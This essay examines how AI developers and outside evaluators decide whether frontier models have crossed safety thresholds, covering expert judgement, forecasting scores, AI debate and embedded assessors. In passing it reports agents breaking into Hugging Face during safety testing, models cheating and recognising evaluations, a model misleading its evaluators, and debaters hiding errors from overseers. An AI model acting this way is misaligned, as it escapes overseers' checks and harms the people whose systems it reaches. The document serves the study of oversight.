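OpenAI, by contrast, treats a model as having reached the level it calls "High" when it can't rule out that it has, and applies the safeguards for that level. It did this for cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, though it had no definite evidence that the model had reached the threshold. The burden of proof is therefore on anyone who claims that a model is safe enough to go without the safeguards.

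Whether this is worthwhile depends on the costs. Let p be the chance that a model has crossed the threshold, C the cost of safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary, and L the loss from leaving out safeguards that were needed. If the safeguards work, a developer should apply them when

p > C / (C + L)

If L is 20 times C, this means applying them whenever p is above about 5%. Anthropic's survey of Opus 4.6 would be almost useless for this decision, because its lowest answer covered 0% to 50%.

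Anthropic has sometimes been cautious in the same way. It applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 before it was sure that the model had crossed its threshold for chemical and biological weapons, and it reasoned similarly in its sabotage report for Opus 4.6. The main difference is that OpenAI's rule would have changed the official classification of Opus 4.6, whereas Anthropic continued to say that the model had not crossed the relevant threshold. The two companies' thresholds cover different dangers, so this comparison doesn't show which company is safer overall.

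OpenAI's rule still requires someone to judge when a possibility is remote enough to exclude. Once models saturate the tests, it may be impossible to rule out that any new model has reached High. Every new model would then get the same classification, and the difficult decision would be whether it had reached the next level. In August 2026 OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", the level above High for cybersecurity. It classified the model as Critical on 1 September. Safeguards also hinder legitimate users, such as security researchers whose requests a model refuses.

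### Informed judges with a stake

Anthropic's staff have good reasons to trust their own judgement. They use each model on real research for weeks and see it fail at things that are hard to test, such as setting priorities or noticing that a plan no longer makes sense. An outsider with a few days' access and fixed tasks would miss many of these failures. With GPT-4o, the testers' impressions were a better guide than OpenAI's measurements.

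But Anthropic's staff also work for a company that profits from releasing models. Many of them will have known which answer would make a release simpler, and the survey's title and introduction reminded them of it. The person who makes the final assessment also holds a senior position at the company.

Any bias could also run the other way, because Anthropic benefits when people believe its models are powerful. Developers in METR's trial overestimated how much AI helped them. If Anthropic's staff made the same mistake about Opus 4.6, they would have been too ready to say that it could replace a researcher, so the small number of positive answers would be stronger evidence that it could not. Anthropic also published details that weakened its case, including the first answers to the survey and the one respondent who thought Mythos Preview already qualified.

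Readers can't easily tell which bias is larger. They can't watch Anthropic's researchers at work or see the records behind the automation index, and METR had to sign a nondisclosure agreement to see the survey's questions. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi writes that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is separate from its management, can request an external review of the August report but had not done so.

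## What makes judgement more reliable

When Anthropic decided that Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold, people read the survey answers, the test scores and their colleagues' comments and formed an overall view. Psychologists call this clinical prediction, because they first studied it in clinics. In mechanical prediction, a rule fixed beforehand combines the evidence, so everyone who applies it gets the same answer. For over 70 years, researchers have compared the two methods by having an expert and a rule predict the same cases and checking both predictions against what happened.

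### Experts and formulas

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts with statistical rules at predicting outcomes such as success in training and reoffending after parole. The rules did at least as well as the experts in almost all of them.

*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) compared experts' predictions with those made by fixed rules in 136 studies of health and behaviour. The rules were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the rules did substantially better in 33–47% of studies, the experts did substantially better in 6–16%, and the two were about level in the rest. Experienced experts had no clear advantage over less experienced ones, and experts did worse relative to the rules when their evidence included an interview.

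A rule can be more reliable than a person's judgement partly because it always gives the same answer to the same evidence, whereas a person may not. Robyn Dawes showed in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that even a crude rule can benefit from this consistency. In one of his examples, an admissions committee's ratings of applicants for a psychology doctorate correlated only 0.19 with professors' ratings of the same students a few years later. Putting three facts about each applicant (an exam score, college grades and the college's selectivity) on a common scale and adding them gave a correlation of 0.48.

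That comparison is somewhat unfair to the committee. It covers only admitted students, whom the committee had picked using its own ratings, and that selection lowers the correlation. The outcome was also an opinion, since professors supplied the later ratings. Dawes still saw a role for people, because someone has to know which facts matter and whether each one counts for or against the applicant.

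A rule can also leave out something obvious. Meehl imagined a formula that predicts a man's weekly visits to the cinema until he breaks his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should overrule the formula. The brilliant pupil at a weak school was a similar exception to Ofqual's model in 2020. But experts who are free to overrule a formula tend to find too many exceptions. In medical diagnosis, where doctors can examine the patient, rules have rarely been clearly better than doctors.

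The more serious objection for AI safety is that a rule needs data on past outcomes. A parole board can fit a formula to the records of thousands of released prisoners, but nobody has a comparable record of which AI models caused a catastrophe. Weighting every factor equally avoids the need to fit the formula, but nobody can check that the formula works without outcomes.

### Rating one thing at a time

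People can instead rate separate features of a case and combine the ratings with a rule. Employers do this in structured job interviews, where the interviewer asks every candidate the same job-related questions and scores each answer against a prepared scale. In an unstructured interview, the interviewer asks whatever seems useful and forms an impression.

In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022), Sackett, Zhang and colleagues compared methods of choosing staff. Structured interviews had an average correlation of 0.42 with later job performance, compared with 0.31 for tests of general mental ability and 0.19 for unstructured interviews. Structured interviews therefore accounted for about 18% of the variation in performance, and unstructured ones for about 4%. The results varied between workplaces, and most studies measured performance by supervisors'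 ratings, which have their own biases.

An unstructured interview can make a prediction worse. In *Belief in the Unstructured Interview* (2013), Dana, Dawes and Peterson had students predict other students' grades. They predicted less accurately after an interview than when they relied only on past grades and other background facts. In some interviews, the interviewee secretly chose answers by a random rule. The interviewers did not notice and still felt they had learned something.

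Overall impressions may be more useful when they come after ratings of specific traits. In the 1950s Daniel Kahneman redesigned the Israeli army's interviews so that interviewers scored six traits, such as punctuality, before giving an overall rating. He recalled in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) that the sum of the six scores predicted soldiers' performance much better than the old interviews had, and that the final intuitive rating did about as well as the sum.

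Anthropic could do something similar with its staff's comments on Opus 4.6. Respondents could rate how well a model revises its plans, notices consequences that tests don't cover and keeps track of a large codebase. Adding up the scores would probably be the wrong way to judge whether a model could replace a researcher, because fast coding does not make up for an inability to plan. Using the lowest score would be better.

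Structuring a judgement makes it less noisy and stops one striking quality from affecting how judges rate the others. It also gives candidates something to prepare for, which was Haig's objection to explicit criteria. An applicant can rehearse answers to known interview questions, and a developer can train a model on a known rubric.

### Sixteen judges who are worth three

Averaging over more judges helps less when they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each judge's rating has random error with a standard deviation of σ, and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average of n ratings is

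σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

The same number of judges with independent errors would have a variance of σ²/n. The group is therefore worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. With 16 judges and a correlation of 0.3, that is 16/5.5, or 2.9. The table shows how quickly the benefit runs out.

| Number of judges | Worth, if the correlation is 0.1 | Worth, if the correlation is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
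| 16 | 6.4 | 2.9 |
| 64 | 8.8 | 3.2 |
| No limit | 10 | 3.3 |

Four judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 are together slightly more reliable than 16 whose errors have a correlation of 0.3. An organiser with a limited budget should therefore look for people who make different errors before adding more people. Nobody knows how correlated the errors of Anthropic's 16 respondents were, but the respondents had the same employer and used many of the same tools.

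The formula covers only random errors. Adding more judges does not reduce a bias they all share, such as a liking for flattery.

Using language models from several companies as judges may add less diversity than the number of companies suggests. Kim, Garg and colleagues found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) that when two models both got a question wrong on one leaderboard, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The errors of larger, more accurate models were closely correlated even when different companies had built them.

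Judges can also become more alike by talking. In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues asked students in Zurich to estimate facts such as the number of murders in Switzerland. When the students saw each other's estimates, their answers moved closer together and they grew more confident, but the group did not become more accurate.

Discussion can make group estimates more accurate if people answer alone first. In *Aggregated Knowledge from a Small Number of Debates Outperforms the Wisdom of Large Crowds* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2018), more than 5,000 people in Buenos Aires wrote down estimates, then discussed some of them in groups of five. The average of four groups' agreed answers was more accurate than the average of everyone's first answers. People probably used the discussion to reject bad reasoning, which averaging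 would have kept. An evaluator who collects written answers first also has a record of who changed their mind.

Blind review removes influences that have nothing to do with the work. For *Nobel and Novice* (2022), Huber, Inoua and colleagues sent the same economics paper to several hundred reviewers. Rejection was recommended by 23% of reviewers who saw a Nobel laureate named as the author, 65% of those who saw his little-known co-author named, and 48% of those who saw no name. METR also hid who had written each software patch from its reviewers.

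These safeguards can all fail. A developer can choose judges from many professions who all depend on that developer for work. A model's habits can reveal its identity to blinded judges, as may have happened with GDPval's graders. Judges may also need to be kept from knowing the consequences of their answers, which METR thought Anthropic's survey had made too obvious.

### Scoring judges against what happens

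The best evidence of good judgement is a record of being right. In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a score for forecasts of events that either happen or don't:

B = (f − o)²

Here f is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

Suppose a researcher says there is a 70% chance that a new model will complete a particular week-long project within three months. The researcher scores (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09, if it does, and 0.7², or 0.49, if it doesn't. An event with a 70% chance fails to happen three times in ten, so a single score means little, and evaluators average scores over many forecasts.

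Researchers get the best average score, which is the lowest, by giving their honest estimate. If the true chance is 70%, saying 70% gives an average score of 0.21, compared with 0.30 for claiming certainty and 0.25 for saying 50%. Anthropic's respondents could not have been scored this way, because someone who ticked "<50%" had not given a specific probability.

Scoring also lets researchers find out what improves judgement. In *Developing Expert Political Judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) analysed four years of a geopolitical forecasting tournament. People randomly assigned to less than an hour of training in probability got Brier scores 6–11% better than those without it.

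These methods work only if someone sees the outcome. When a company withholds a model because its testers think the model is dangerous, the company never learns whether releasing it would have done harm. Other outcomes become known too late to help. If a model's effect on research becomes clear only after two years, the developer will already have made many similar decisions using the same judges.

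Rare disasters are also hard to learn from. If an event has a 1% chance, a judge who says 1% has an expected Brier score of 0.0099, and one who says 0% has 0.0100 (lower is better). The judge who says 0% will still score slightly better 99 times out of 100. It would take a very long record to tell the two apart, though a 1% risk and no risk may call for different safeguards.

Evaluators can get feedback sooner by scoring forecasts of smaller events, such as whether outside testers will get past a safeguard within a month, but these events are a new proxy. Forecasters can raise their average score by choosing easy questions, and a forecaster who has predicted no incident has a reason not to report one.

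### Letting models argue

Some judges lack the time, documents or skill to check a claim themselves. One proposal is to have two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a person decides between them. Each side is supposed to expose the other's errors, so that the judge has to follow only the points in dispute.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of debate in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Judges answered questions about long stories they could not read. Two copies of a model argued for different answers and could quote the story, and a program checked that the quotations were real. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had no help. When the judges were weaker language models, accuracy rose from 48% to 76%.

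Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. Wen and colleagues later found that a model trained for approval misled its evaluators, but those evaluators heard from only one side. In a debate, an opponent can point to a contrary passage in the text, which makes it harder to persuade the judges of something false. The checked quotations also gave the judges some reliable facts, which many real disputes lack.

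A second 2024 study, *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, tested debate on more kinds of task, with only language models as judges. Debate worked better than a single adviser. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, it clearly helped only when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. Results on other tasks, such as mathematics, were mixed.

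*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) extended tests of debate to people with strong opinions, who judged factual claims about COVID-19. Debate improved accuracy by about 10% over a single AI adviser. It helped sceptics, who needed it most, less than people whose beliefs were already mainstream.

In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues studied how well oversight works when the system under supervision is much more capable than its supervisor. They had language models play four oversight games and rated both sides on a scale like the one used for chess. They estimated that if the supervised system were 400 points ahead in general ability, oversight would succeed 52% of the time in debate and between 9% and 14% in the other three games. Even in debate, the supervisor would fail about half the time, which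 is not much protection against a dangerous system.

A dishonest debater can also hide a mistake in a long argument. If an argument has 100 independent steps, each of which looks 99% certain, the chance that they are all correct is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false without being able to find the faulty step. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) describes a form of debate designed to deal with this problem. One side divides the claim into parts, and the other gives each part a probability. The paper proves that honesty can win under certain conditions, including that the conclusion does not depend on tiny changes in those probabilities.

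In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during safety testing. Researchers from two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, investigated what the agents had done, and had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to other AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, wrote that the results were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported. Two opposing agents in a debate might have caught more of the errors, but they might also have missed the same things, and then the judge would not have heard about them.

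### Fresh tests

Evaluators try to deal with contamination by replacing a leaked test with a new one or by keeping its questions private. It is unclear whether privacy also delays saturation. A private test can still leak, because a developer that hosts its own model sees every question an evaluator sends to the model.

New tests are also becoming expensive. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that EquiStamp, a testing company, was asked to build a harder cybersecurity benchmark from serious, unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, said that one flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000 and that his company would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

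Even a secret test covers only the dangers its designers thought of. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% tested only known risks with predetermined triggers. Only two looked for entirely unforeseen behaviour. Searching for such behaviour requires people, or other models, to explore without a fixed list and judge whether anything strange they find is dangerous.

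Yu and colleagues also found that 79% of the benchmarks relied mainly or entirely on pass or fail rates, which can hide large differences in risk. Suppose two services use models that each give a harmful answer to 2% of dangerous requests. If one service gets a dangerous request in every 1,000 messages and the other in every 10,000, the first produces 20 harmful answers per million messages and the second produces 2. Risk also depends on how serious each answer is, but only 36 of the benchmarks distinguished between levels of harm, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale. A severity score may therefore be one researcher's unexplained opinion.

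A test with new questions can also be unreliable if the model recognises that it is a test. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that models increasingly cheat and recognise when they are being evaluated. They may then behave differently from how they would in ordinary use.

### Outside evaluators

Outside evaluators are supposed to correct for a developer's interest in a favourable verdict, but developers give them access voluntarily. Axios reported in the summer of 2026 that some testers were getting days with a new model instead of weeks, often through a shared connection with usage limits. Chan said that evaluators have to stay on the companies' "good side".

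More time and access gave the Hugging Face investigation better evidence. OpenAI at first planned for two days on site, but the visit grew to six days over three trips. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, the researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last trip, after they had pointed out gaps.

METR and Redwood praised the access they eventually got and stood by their findings. They also told readers that they had changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after comments from OpenAI, and that fear of deterring other developers from inviting evaluators had affected their judgement about what to write and redact. An evaluator can therefore be under pressure even when it is honest and the developer isn't paying it.

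METR's 11-week examination of Anthropic is the best evidence so far that outsiders with good access reach their own conclusions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the company's heavy redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the redacted details could help other developers go faster.

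### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed independent evaluators in the company. Embedded evaluators have access similar to an employee's, so they can watch a model during training and ask staff about decisions. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

Six days later Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, will lead the work. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Anthropic said it would pay Accenture directly for now, but that the funding should eventually come from a common pool or governments.

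On the day of Anthropic's announcement, more than 100 researchers published minimum conditions for evaluators' independence. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that, under these conditions, evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developer and accept no payment that depends on their findings. Accenture helps businesses adopt AI, so it may have trouble meeting the first condition if much of that work involves Anthropic's products. METR takes no money from AI companies, but critics have questioned its ties to Anthropic's staff and investors.

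On 5 October both developers were also still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before control their own conclusions. It reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve the full text. Developers have real secrets to protect, but information about how a model works may also be evidence of how dangerous it is.

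OpenAI announced its first four embedded assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table gives their initial tasks and limits.

| Assessor | Task | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with OpenAI choosing which staff they can speak to |
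| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with no publication of results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the assessors can get material outsiders rarely see, including source code and training data. OpenAI can't remove Apollo's findings just because they are unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

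But the assessors still have much less access than an employee. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale said that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal.

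Choosing who speaks to an assessor can bias the result even if everyone tells the truth. If one employee in 20 knows about a problem, an assessor who interviews 20 people at random has a 64% chance of speaking to at least one who knows. A list chosen by managers could easily include none. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

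The assessors' tasks are also limited. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi points out that none of the four assessors has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. He welcomes the programme as a first step but does not think it fulfils Altman's promise. None of these assessors had published a report by late November, so there is no evidence yet of how much embedding assessors improves a safety verdict.

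### Publishing the questions

METR could criticise the wording of Anthropic's survey only because Anthropic had shown METR the questions. If Anthropic had published them, any reader could have spotted the same problems. Publishing survey questions is a remedy for misleading wording and selective reporting, and it does little harm when the questions contain no trade secrets.

OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists similar details that outside assessments should disclose, including the system tested, the tools it had, how hard the evaluators tried to bring out its abilities and how they checked the results. A reader who knows that a model had only basic tools can give less weight to a low score.

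A developer can publish its survey questions even if it keeps its test questions private, because nobody can train a model on "How likely is it that this model could replace you?" Staff who know the questions in advance could agree on their answers, so publishing after the survey is safer. Even if the questions are neutral, a developer could influence the result through the choice of respondents or follow-up conversations, so readers also need the sampling method and the original answers.

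### Deciding in advance what an unclear result means

Anthropic had no fixed rule for interpreting its Opus 4.6 survey. A rule set in advance prevents people from interpreting an awkward result to suit themselves.

There is some evidence from medicine that registering a study's main outcome in advance matters. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined large American trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease. Before 2000, when researchers did not have to register their main outcome in advance, 17 of 30 trials found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of 25 afterwards. Other things changed over the same period, including the quality of ordinary care, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

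A rule with a numerical threshold can still require difficult judgement. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained pace of progress before AI contributed much to research, provided that the acceleration is plausibly due to AI. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, METR found that Anthropic's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

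If Anthropic goes by the central estimate of 1.9, the model is just below the threshold of 2. But the interval extends both above and below 2, so Anthropic can't be confident either that progress has doubled or that it hasn't. The model has therefore crossed if Anthropic needs confidence to rule a crossing out, but not if it needs confidence to declare one. OpenAI's precautionary rule settles such cases by requiring the safeguards whenever the company can't rule out the danger. The result also depends on the baseline, because METR compared recent growth with the rate before October 2025, when AI may already have been speeding up the work.

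In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its assessment or see the redacted evidence. In the filing for its share sale, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

A developer can also get around a fixed rule by setting the threshold too high or changing it as a model gets close to it. But a revision may be an honest improvement, as Anthropic's changes to its threshold for automated research may have been. To show that the new wording did not decide the result, a developer can judge the next model by both the old rule and the new one.
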